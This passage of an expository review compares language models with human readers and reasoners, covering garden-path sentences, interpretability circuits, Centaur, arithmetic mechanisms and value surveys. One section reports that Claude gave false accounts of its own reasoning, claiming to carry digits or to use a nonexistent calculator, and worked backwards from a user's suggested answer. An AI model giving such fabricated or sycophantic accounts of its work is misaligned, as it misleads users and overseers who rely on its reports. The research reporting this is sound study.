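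For the other three types of garden path, GPT-5 did better on the unambiguous versions, as it should if the ambiguity misleads it. But some of the expected answers are debatable. For example, the expected answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?" is "no", though someone who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights.

Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a model that guesses on yes/no questions gets about half of them right. The smallest Qwen model answered 45 per cent of the garden-path questions correctly, while the larger Qwen-14B answered only 19.5 per cent correctly without reasoning. The larger model's errors are too consistent to be guesses, and its score is closer to the human average of 26 per cent.

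The difficulty ranking of the seven structures tended to be closer to people's for larger models. The rank correlation reached 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini, although a ranking of seven items is a coarse measure. Models also usually did worse on a hard sentence than on its easier version, as people do. The exceptions were very weak models, which failed on both versions, and very strong ones, which succeeded on both. A human-like gap can therefore appear and then disappear as models improve, so it is weak evidence of a human-like process.

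### Finding features inside a model

To find out why a model prefers one interpretation, researchers need to know what its internal vectors represent. Single numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret. In one model, researchers found a number that was high for sentences about the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, therefore used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that break a vector x down into features that are easier to interpret:

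f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

The first line turns the vector into a much longer list of features, f, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. The second line uses those features to build an approximate copy of the vector, x̂. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to make the copy accurate while keeping most features at zero. Each autoencoder for Pythia-70m, the smaller of the two models in the study, has 32,768 features, and only a few are active for any given word. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For example, one feature is active on subjects and another on the word "the".

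A label is only a hypothesis about what the feature does, so Hanna and Mueller also measured each feature's effect on the model's predictions. They used fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma would fit the misleading reading, in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make "the bill" the subject of a new clause. The model's preference is the difference between the two probabilities:

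m = P(",") − P("was")

If switching off a feature, by setting it to zero, changes m a great deal, the feature matters. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Hanna and Mueller estimated the effect:

effect ≈ activation × (change in m per unit of activation)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.4, and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation. Switching the feature off should then lower m by about 0.12. The rate can vary with activation, so the researchers averaged it over several values between zero and the actual activation. They kept features with an effect above 0.1, which left 65 for NP/Z sentences and 155 for NP/S sentences, and labelled all of them by hand. Such a set of features, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

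### Two readings and no repair

Most of the features in Pythia-70m's circuits detected single words, and these were mainly in the early layers. Some of them, such as the feature for "the", affected the model's preference even though they had nothing to do with either structure. Later layers contained features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Pythia therefore combined information about structure with shallow cues.

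Hanna and Mueller then changed several structural features at once in NP/Z fragments. They turned the subject features up and the object features off at the last noun, and adjusted the features for the ends of clauses. Pythia switched from the misleading reading to the correct one. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

The model's features for both readings were active at the same time. In a separate test, a small network trained to identify the grammatical relation between the verb and the noun also gave both readings substantial probability. Researchers still disagree about how many structures people consider at once, so this result alone does not show that the model differs from people.

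The differences are clearer after the disambiguating word. Hanna and Mueller distinguish two ways to recover from a garden path. In repair, the system goes back to its earlier structural features and selects or corrects them. In reanalysis, it ignores them and builds the structure again from the words. According to *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026), models of human reading that include reanalysis have explained garden-path slowdowns better than models without it.

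Hanna and Mueller looked for either process by asking questions about complete sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled." Pythia did no better than chance. Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google, correctly answered 83 per cent of the questions about NP/S sentences and 71 per cent of those about NP/Z sentences. They compared the features Gemma used to answer the questions with the features it had used to predict the next word. The overlap was zero for NP/S sentences and 0.2 per cent for NP/Z sentences.

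Gemma thus showed no sign of repair. It did not seem to build a new structure either, because the features that most influenced its answers were largely unrelated to grammar. Some that favoured "yes" were active on expressions of agreement like "Certainly" and "Of course". Turning the earlier subject and object features up or down hardly changed its accuracy.

### How far to trust the features

These circuits are incomplete. Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by switching off every feature outside it and checking how much of the model's preference remains. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full preference. Pythia's NP/S circuit scored only 0.20. The NP/Z circuit scored 3.48, presumably because it lacked features that normally push against the preference. A score close to 1 would require many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to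 label comfortably by hand.

A low score does not undermine the finding that both readings are active, because that requires only some features for each. It matters much more for the claim that repair and reanalysis are missing, because weak structural features could have fallen below the threshold. This is especially likely with a yes/no question, where features that favour "yes" or "no" have the largest effects. Hanna and Mueller accept that they cannot rule out reanalysis. The models are also small by current standards, with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

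Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to judge how well sparse autoencoders work. *Priors in Time* (2025) tested them on 50 garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. The features of a verb and its subject should be about equally similar in a garden-path sentence and its control, because both sentences have the same final structure. But with ordinary sparse autoencoders, the similarity varied widely. Some features researchers find may therefore depend on how the autoencoder divides up the vector.

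### From early layers to late ones

Researchers can calculate surprisals at the inner layers of larger models, which lets them study these models without labelling features. The simplest method, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and feeds an inner layer's vector into the part of the model that produces word probabilities.

On ordinary text, surprisals from earlier layers often fit reading times better than those from the last layer. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* suggests that this is because early layers use less context, as readers with limited memory do. In the models it tested, surprisals from the earliest layers most resembled those of a bigram model.

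In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion used eye movements from people reading English as a second language. They chose the best inner layer on eleven texts and tested it on a twelfth. The chosen layer predicted reading times better than the last layer in 21 of 24 comparisons, but usually by very little. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's surprisal for "improves" was 8.9 at the chosen layer and 1.6 at the last, yet the reading times predicted from the two values were almost the same. Hayakawa and Saggion also warn against equating layers with stages of human thought.

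Garden-path sentences show the opposite pattern. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, found that later layers better estimate the difficulty of these sentences, although they still underestimate it. This makes sense, because a model that barely uses context cannot register the problem with "ran" after "While the man hunted the deer". The finding also means that no single layer behaves like a reader, and that no inner layer accounts for the full difficulty of garden paths.

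### What a garden path leaves behind

A transformer computes its vectors for "the deer" when it reads those words, and later words cannot change them. The vectors are therefore identical in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", though the man hunts the deer only in the second. In the first sentence, only the vectors from "ran" onwards can reflect the correct reading. Ding asked whether the model relies on the earlier or the later vectors when it processes subsequent text.

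The abandoned reading still influences human readers. In a 2006 experiment by Roger van Gompel and colleagues, people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 29.1 per cent when the first sentence had a comma.

Ding measured a similar influence in models through the odds that they would treat "the baby" as the object in "While the nurse washed the baby". A garden-path sentence might change these odds merely by suggesting that the writer leaves out commas. Ding therefore subtracted the effect of leaving out the comma after a verb that cannot take an object:

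trace = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

Each term is the log odds after a sentence of that kind, such as "While the man slept the deer ran into the woods". The main test covered 22 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the trace was positive in all of them. On average, it roughly doubled the odds of an object, which is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man does hunt the deer.

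To locate the trace, Ding replaced the vectors for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the model already treats the deer as a subject. In the two largest models tested this way, this almost removed the trace, while replacing the vectors for "ran into the woods" left it largely intact. These models had therefore kept the old reading in the vectors for "the deer", where they first computed it, and still used it when processing later text.

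Masked transformers such as BERT do not have this limitation. They fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so their vectors for "the deer" can reflect "ran". In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) found that the disambiguating word caused less disruption in three masked models than in two versions of GPT-2, especially in NP/Z sentences. They caution that the sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the two kinds of model need different measures of surprisal.

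A statement can also keep influencing a model after the text corrects it, even when the correction doesn't involve grammar. When Ding's test text gave Thursday as the day of a meeting and then corrected it to Monday, eight of nine models still leaned towards Thursday more than they did when Thursday was the day of a different event.

### Same wrong answer, same cause?

Ding found no relationship between the strength of the trace a sentence left and how often models answered wrongly. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, the correlation across sentences ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Both measures were fairly reliable, so noise is unlikely to have hidden a strong link. This is evidence that the trace is not what leads models to say that the man hunted the deer.

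This fits Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma uses different features to answer questions than to predict words. A model can keep the wrong structure and still give its wrong answer for another reason, such as a guess about what hunters usually hunt or a general tendency to say "yes". People's wrong answers may also have more than one cause, since people gave almost as many when the clauses were in the easier order.

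Verbs like "wash" offer a clearer comparison, because a plausible guess cannot justify a "yes" to "Did the boy wash the dog?" Researchers could replace a model's vectors for "the dog" with those from a version of the sentence with a comma, then ask the question. If the wrong answers disappeared, the old structure was causing them. Researchers cannot do this to people, but they could ask people to complete fragments after some sentences and answer questions after others. If the sentences that most influenced later completions were also the ones people misread most often, the lingering structure would probably explain both, and people would differ from the models Ding tested.

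## From human-like answers to human-like reasoning

Language models misread some of the same sentences as people, though probably not always for the same reasons. Reasoning could be different, because if hard problems have few solutions, as the contravariance principle holds, people and models that solve the same puzzle might have to solve it in similar ways. Psychologists can test this with tasks they have spent decades designing, in which the pattern of a person's choices gives clues to how the person made them.

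### Thirty tasks for people and models

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine succeeds if its conversation passes for a person's. Some models now succeed, including GPT-4.5, which people judged to be human 73 per cent of the time in a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), Rmus, Hardy and colleagues propose a "Process Turing Test", which compares how people and machines go about a task. Like Block, they think that matching behaviour can come from different processes. Their method deserves a close look because three of the four authors, including Rmus, work for a company called Proof of Human, which, judging by its name, seems to have a commercial interest in telling people from machines.

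The researchers gave 30 short tasks to 100 people recruited online and kept the results of 97, because technical problems had affected the other three. Three AI agents, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each completed the whole set 50 times. All three models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The agents used the same web pages as the people. On each turn, an agent received a screenshot and returned an action, such as the coordinates of a click.

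Each task has one main score and several process features, most of which come from earlier research on people. When people repeat a list of digits, for example, the score is how well they do overall. The process features include whether they remember the start and end of the list better than the middle, and how often they swap digits. On a CAPTCHA that asks users to click on certain pictures, people and agents scored about equally well but clicked on the pictures in different orders.

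On 13 of the 30 tasks, the scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. For each task, Rmus and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that estimates from the process features whether a person or an agent produced a given run. They measured its success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that, given one random human run and one random agent run, the classifier rates the human run as more likely to come from a person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

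| Tasks | AUC from the score alone | AUC from process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with similar scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 tasks with different scores | 0.80 | 0.87 |

On the 13 tasks, the score barely helped distinguish people from agents, as expected, but the process features worked as well as they did on the other tasks. Equal scores therefore did not indicate that people and agents used similar methods.

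The comparison somewhat favours the process features. A classifier that can use several numbers has an advantage over one that has a single score. Rmus and colleagues also trained the classifiers on some runs of the same three models they used for testing, so the classifiers may have learned those models' habits and could fail on others. Some features may reflect how agents used the web pages, since a person moves a mouse while an agent returns coordinates. Others, such as accuracy at each level of difficulty, only break the score down further. They can show that two systems do badly on different items, but not what steps either system takes.

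### Choosing between four decks

The Iowa Gambling Task shows how similar results can come from different strategies. The player repeatedly takes a card from one of four decks, which all produce wins and losses. Decks C and D are less risky than A and B, but the player has to learn this from experience. The usual version has 100 turns, while Rmus and colleagues used ten.

Suppose two players each choose a safe deck on seven turns out of ten and finish with about the same balance. One tries all four decks early on and abandons a deck whenever it produces a loss. The other takes seven cards in a row from deck C, whatever happens, and spends the last three turns on decks A and B. The process features can separate them:

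- **Stickiness** is how often the player repeats the previous choice.
- **Win-stay** is how often the player repeats a choice after a win.
- **Lose-shift** is how often the player changes decks after a loss.
- **Deck entropy** is how evenly the choices are spread over the four decks.
- **Learning slope** is how much more often the player chooses safe decks in the second half than in the first.

Rmus and colleagues measure how far a model is from people by taking the difference between the model's average and people's average on each feature and dividing it by the standard deviation (the typical spread). They average the results over the features, so a distance of 1 means the averages are typically one standard deviation apart. On this task, Gemini's distance from people was 0.56, GPT-5's was 1.91 and Claude's was 3.32.

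A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a distance of 0.81, which made it more human-like by this measure than GPT-5 or Claude. It seems unlikely to reason more like a person than they do. People who have seen only a few cards are still partly guessing, and a weak model may resemble them because it chooses without much of a strategy.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Perhaps these models differ from people only because nobody trained them to make choices as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, describe the most ambitious attempt at such training. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The collection, called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict these choices and named the result Centaur.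 Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, who both co-wrote the Process Turing Test, also worked on Centaur.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a model of human cognition that can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They tested it on people whose data they had left out of training. On average, its predictions were equivalent to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama. Models that psychologists had built for particular tasks reached about 57 per cent, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

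Centaur also predicted people's choices in some experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a familiar learning task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another was a gambling task with three options, while the most similar experiments in the training data had two. Centaur even predicted people's answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had kept such problems out of the training data.

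Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating a whole session, because the model is given the person's actual choices so far. In a simulation, it has to continue from its own earlier choices, so its mistakes can build up. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur produced human-like simulations in three tasks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also tested Centaur this way and gives a less favourable verdict on it as a substitute for participants.

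### The case against Centaur

Psychologists criticised Centaur soon after its release, partly because it lacks basic human limits. Most people can repeat about seven digits, but Bowers (2025) found that Centaur could sometimes repeat 256 perfectly. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to, which no person can do. These tests are revealing because they go beyond the range in which people and Centaur had agreed. A model with a human-like memory should start to fail on long lists, whether or not it had seen long lists in training.

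Some evidence about timing supports Binz and colleagues. People usually take longer to respond when their options are more evenly balanced, which is called Hick's law. The uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for more of the variation in people's response times than Llama's did (58 per cent against 40, in a statistical model that also allowed for other differences in the data). But Centaur itself does not take longer over hard choices. Like surprisal, its probabilities predict human delays through a linking hypothesis.

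Another criticism is that Centaur relies on shortcuts. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. With everything removed except the list of choices, it beat them on two. It also beat them on all four when given a false instruction to choose J every time, although a participant who obeyed that instruction would have behaved very differently.

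These results show that some of Centaur's success comes from patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. They are weaker evidence that it fails to understand instructions. Its predictions were always better with the original text than with any altered version. Centaur was also trained to predict participants, not to obey instructions. If the instruction in a transcript is to choose J every time but the participant chooses other keys, a good predictor should predict that the participant will keep ignoring the instruction.

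*Centaur: A model without a theory* raises a deeper objection, that even perfect predictions would not explain anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop it in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of memory should rule some things out. For instance, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. But if someone trained Centaur on data with that pattern, it would probably learn to predict it. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They also note that the Centaur paper made a more modest claim about unifying psychology when it appeared in *Nature* in 2025 than in its 2024 version.

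In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like performance the "ascription fallacy". They gave other language models information about one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on people's choices, and some predicted those choices about as well as Centaur. If that result is right, a good fit on this task does not require whatever Centaur learned from Psych-101. But the result is based on only 300 decisions, and the researchers had to estimate many of the probabilities by asking a model the same question 150 times, at a setting that makes it give nearly the same answer each time.

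### What defenders can still claim

Shah and colleagues argue that a match with human behaviour is better evidence when it covers many related findings, because coincidences and convenient choices of measure are then less likely to explain it. They cite Centaur as an example of such breadth, but think behavioural fit alone is not enough.

Centaur can also be useful without working like a mind. Binz and colleagues used its predictions to find choices that an existing theory of decision-making got wrong, and then improved the theory. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran each one on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people that had not been used to develop them, and report that such theories can generalize to people. *Toward an automated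 science of the mind* (2026) proposes a similar use for Centaur, but warns that researchers must keep checking any simulator against new human data.

Working psychologists lose little by accepting this defence, since a theory that correctly predicts real people is valuable wherever the idea came from. But anyone who accepts it also grants the critics' main point, because the evidence for the theory then comes from the people and not from Centaur.

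### Training on the process itself

Rmus and colleagues included Centaur in a smaller comparison. Because Centaur can only read text, they used three tasks that are easy to put into words. The first was the Iowa Gambling Task. In the second, the player sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. In the third, the player pays to uncover numbers before deciding which of two rows has the higher values.

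Centaur's average distance from people over the three tasks was 0.44, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude. A new classifier, trained without Centaur's runs, classified 44 per cent of them as human, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5 and none for Gemini or Claude. Training on human choices had therefore made Centaur's pattern of behaviour more human-like, as well as its individual answers.

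They then trained five other models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. One method taught them to predict each choice that people made in a particular task. The other added a penalty for differences in the process features:

loss = error in predicting choices + λ × Σ wₖ × [(model's feature k − human average) / human spread]²

Training minimizes the loss. λ sets how much the features matter compared with the choices, and wₖ weights each feature. Suppose the model has just chosen deck C in the Iowa Gambling Task and gives it a probability of 0.30 on the next turn. Its stickiness on that turn is 0.30. If its average stickiness over the session is one standard deviation below the human average, stickiness adds λ × wₖ to the loss, and training pushes the model to repeat its previous choice more often.

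This resembles fine-tuning a model on reading times, in that researchers use a trace of the human process as a training target. The table shows how often the classifier classified the trained models as human.

| Training | Features used in training | Other features of the same task | A different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| On people's choices in the task | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| On choices and process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |

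Training on process features worked very well for the features the models had trained on, and one model passed as human in 90.5 per cent of its runs. Most of the advantage disappeared on other features of the same task, and nearly all of it on a different task. The models still kept a little of their gain, since the same five had passed about 11 per cent of the time on the main test before this training.

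If training had given the models a more human way of reasoning, it should have shown up in measures they were not trained on. The smallest model had instead learned to reproduce certain averages. After training on process features, its distance from people was only 0.06, the lowest of any model, but on a different task it was 0.73. Centaur, which was trained more broadly, held up better, with 43 per cent of its runs passing as human on the other features. However, Rmus and colleagues did not test Centaur on an equivalent of the last column, and training one model on many tasks might carry over better than training it on one.

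The result also means that processing signatures are good evidence of a shared process only while nobody has trained the model to produce them. Once developers know which features a test uses, they can train a model to match them, and testers then need new ones. For this reason, Rmus and colleagues suggest continually generating new tasks.

### How models add two numbers

Researchers have examined how language models do simple addition internally, so their method doesn't have to be guessed from behaviour alone. Most people learn to add 36 and 59 on paper in columns. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95.

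*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes two paths that run at the same time when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this question. One estimates the sum as somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they determine the answer, because 95 is the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5.

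When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign of that procedure in the computation that produced the answer. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying, but it had to learn to add by getting answers right, and that training didn't require it to carry.

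The tracing method captures only part of what the model computes, so it cannot completely rule out a carrying step somewhere else. But other researchers have also found unfamiliar methods in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The best of them, Llama 3.1 8B, got 98 per cent right. They found that the models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

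a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each T is like a clock face with T hours. On the ten-hour face, the hand points to 6 for the number 36, because only the last digit matters. To add 59, the model turns the hand by 59 hours. Five full turns bring it back to 6, and the remaining 9 hours take it to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the 100-hour face, the hand ends at 95. Together, the circles and a straight line form a kind of helix, or spiral.

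To check that the models use this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, one of the three models. They then replaced its internal vector for the new number with one calculated from the helix for the original number. This moved the model towards the original answer about 86 per cent as strongly as inserting the model's real vector for the original number did. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, including division, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B also uses circular representations for questions about months, such as which month comes six months after August.

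Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found processing closer to column addition. In several models, largely separate groups of units produce the hundreds, tens and ones of a three-digit answer. In one example, a model is adding 347 and 231, which makes 578. The researchers replace the activity of the ones group with its activity from another sum, 261 + 512 = 773. The answer becomes 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the ones group's activity had exactly this effect in 51 per cent of cases. In the larger Llama 3 70B, it did so in only 24 per cent.

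Unlike a pupil, these models work on all the columns at once. Carrying also seems to happen in a separate part of the network. When Baeumel and colleagues inserted activity from a sum in which the ones add up to more than nine, the last digit of the answer usually changed without the tens digit going up by 1.

The three accounts may partly describe the same thing. A circle with ten positions is one way to compute a last digit, and both Anthropic's model and those of Baeumel and colleagues handle the last digit separately. None of the three accounts matches the explanation Claude gave.

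### Written reasoning as a record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The addition example does not directly show that this text is an inaccurate record of how they reach the answer. Claude gave its one-word answer first and explained it afterwards, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it. Reasoning written before the answer can help, because the model's own text becomes part of its input. GPT-5 scored much better on garden-path questions when it reasoned at length, which suggests that the extra computation improves its answers.

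The reasoning a model writes out can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Anthropic researchers compared Claude's written steps with its internal processing on two problems. One required the square root of 0.64. Claude wrote that it would find the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the model. The other required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not work out. It sometimes wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation.

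In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. It had worked backwards from the user's answer while presenting the steps in the normal order. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's written calculation changed to match. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

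Shah and colleagues summarise broader research on the faithfulness of written reasoning, which has found similar problems. A model's written reasoning sometimes justifies an answer that was already fixed, or leaves out what influenced the answer. In some cases, researchers can read the answer from the model's internal state before the model writes any reasoning. People also misjudge the causes of their own decisions, so an inaccurate explanation is not in itself a sign of a non-human process, although an adult who describes carrying the 1 has usually done it.

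Shah and colleagues also discuss proposals to treat the length of a model's written reasoning as a counterpart to human response time, on the assumption that both increase with difficulty. Such a correlation could be useful for prediction, but it would not show that models and people find a task difficult for the same reason. Length can also depend on the style or format a user asks for.

A model's written reasoning is best treated as a hypothesis about how it reached its answer. Researchers can test this hypothesis without examining the model's internals, either by changing a step in the text and seeing whether the answer changes, or by adding a misleading hint and checking whether the model mentions it. If changing a step has no effect on the answer, the model probably did not use that step to reach it.

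### Predicting the next mistake

A process can differ from a person's and still be as good or better. Turning the hands of several clocks is a sound way to add, and a memory for 256 digits is an advantage in most situations. These studies do not show that models cannot reason. The problem is that a good or human-like score does not let an observer predict a model's mistakes from the mistakes people make.

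People who add large numbers on paper, for example, start from the right, so they have worked out every carry by the time they reach the left-most column. Language models write from left to right, so they have to produce the left-most digit first. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), they look one column ahead for a carry and make errors when the carry starts further to the right.

Take two sums that both require two carries:

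- 247 + 266 = 513. The tens, 4 and 6, already make ten, so a model that looks one column ahead can see that the first digit must be 5.
- 247 + 256 = 503. The tens, 4 and 5, make only nine. They reach ten because of a carry from the ones, which is two columns away from the first digit, so the model may wrongly start with 4.

A pupil who carries from the right should find these sums about equally hard, so a teacher who saw the pupil get the first one right could reasonably expect the second to be right too. That expectation would be unsafe for a model that works in this way, even if it scored higher than the pupil overall. The example applies to models that write one digit at a time without showing their working. Models that produce three digits as a single token, or use a calculator, would have other weak points.

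Anyone who relies on a model needs to know something about its method or test it on the kinds of problem it will face. A test designed for people may be a poor substitute, because its questions were chosen to reveal human weaknesses. For example, someone writing an arithmetic test for pupils would vary the number of carries but would have no reason to vary how many columns a carry passes through, which is what matters for a model that looks only one column ahead.

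## From human-like moral talk to human-like values

Questionnaires about values are also tests designed for people. They are useful because people's answers tend to go together with their conduct. Someone who says that lying is wrong, and who hands back extra change in a shop, is probably less likely than others to cheat on an expense claim. Language models give many of the same answers, so it is tempting to draw the same conclusion about them:

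1. In people, certain words and choices indicate a value that also governs other situations.
2. A model produces the same words and choices.
3. So the model has the value.
4. So the model will act on the value in other situations.

The dissociations in reading and reasoning mainly weaken the fourth step. We can infer from a person's answers how they will act in untested situations because the same value influences both. If something else produces a model's answers, the model may act quite differently in the next situation, much as models that matched people's agreement errors in prepositional phrases failed to match them in relative clauses. The dissociations do not affect the second step. If a model recommends telling the truth in 95 of 100 test cases, it has done so regardless of how it produced those answers, and people who need it only for very similar cases have some reason to rely on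 it.

The third step depends on what "value" means. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as traits that it can express in text. By this definition, a model that regularly uses honest-sounding language has the value of honesty, but we can't infer from this how it will behave elsewhere. The third step needs a stronger definition, in which a value governs choices across situations. A model could have such a value without a human-like process behind it, so the dissociations do not refute the third step either.

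How much an answer reveals depends on how often someone without the value would give it:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | value) / P(answer | no value)

If 90 per cent of honest people and 45 per cent of dishonest people say they would own up to a mistake, then this answer doubles the odds that the speaker is honest. But developers train models to give answers that people approve of. If models with and without the value of honesty would both give this answer 90 per cent of the time, it is no evidence that a model has that value.

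A language model's moral talk may sound sincere. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to perceive a mind behind human-like language "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They recommend judging each capacity separately, using evidence beyond fluent performance.

### Rewording the question

If a model's answers come from a value, they should not depend much on how the question is formatted. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and varied only the format, for example by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's number instead of its text. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to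 1, and the format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

The models' preferences were also unstable when the researchers measured them indirectly. The models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as an individualist and a collectivist version of the same letter. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Telling the model that it was a career coach rather than a hiring manager or job applicant also changed them on three.

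These results show that a change of format can outweigh a real cultural difference. People's answers also depend on the format of a survey, and Khan and colleagues did not measure how far people would shift under the same changes, so the results do not establish that models are less stable than people.

Even among people, a few answers can be a poor guide to the rest. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then tried to recover the groups using fewer of them. With only a few dimensions, the results were close to chance, both for people's answers and for answers that models gave on behalf of each country. This finding is about countries, not individuals, but it is a reason to be cautious about the first step of the inference as well.

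### Many choices and one ranking

A single answer may be an accident of wording, but hundreds of choices that fit together are harder to dismiss. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then looked for a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one:

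P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is the variance of that utility, which allows for inconsistent choices. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns 0 into 50 per cent and 1 into about 84 per cent. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

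The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1 per cent of the triples tested, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal vectors. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings extend beyond the forced choices, although naming a painting is still a verbal response rather than an action.

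When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices followed a hyperbolic discount curve, as people's often do. The curve probably has a different cause in the model, because people who take the money now avoid waiting for it, while the model receives no money either way.

Other choices were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced GPT-4o to favour one country in each pair, the model again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

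Khan and colleagues conclude that the method largely created the ranking. That is possible, because forced choices can make a negligible leaning look like a firm preference. In an extreme example from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), nearly all the open-weight models tended to pick whichever of two identical portfolios came first. Mazeika and colleagues used both orders, which should cancel that particular bias. The neutral answers are not decisive either, because developers would want a model's answers to treat all lives as equal. To find out which result matters, researchers would have to test which one predicts how the model actually allocates something, such as medical aid.

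A single ranking may also be too simple to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) controls for order, wording and option labels, and concludes that several underlying rankings predict a model's choices better than one. Its test items include moral dilemmas, jokes and factual comparisons.

### Small changes to the options

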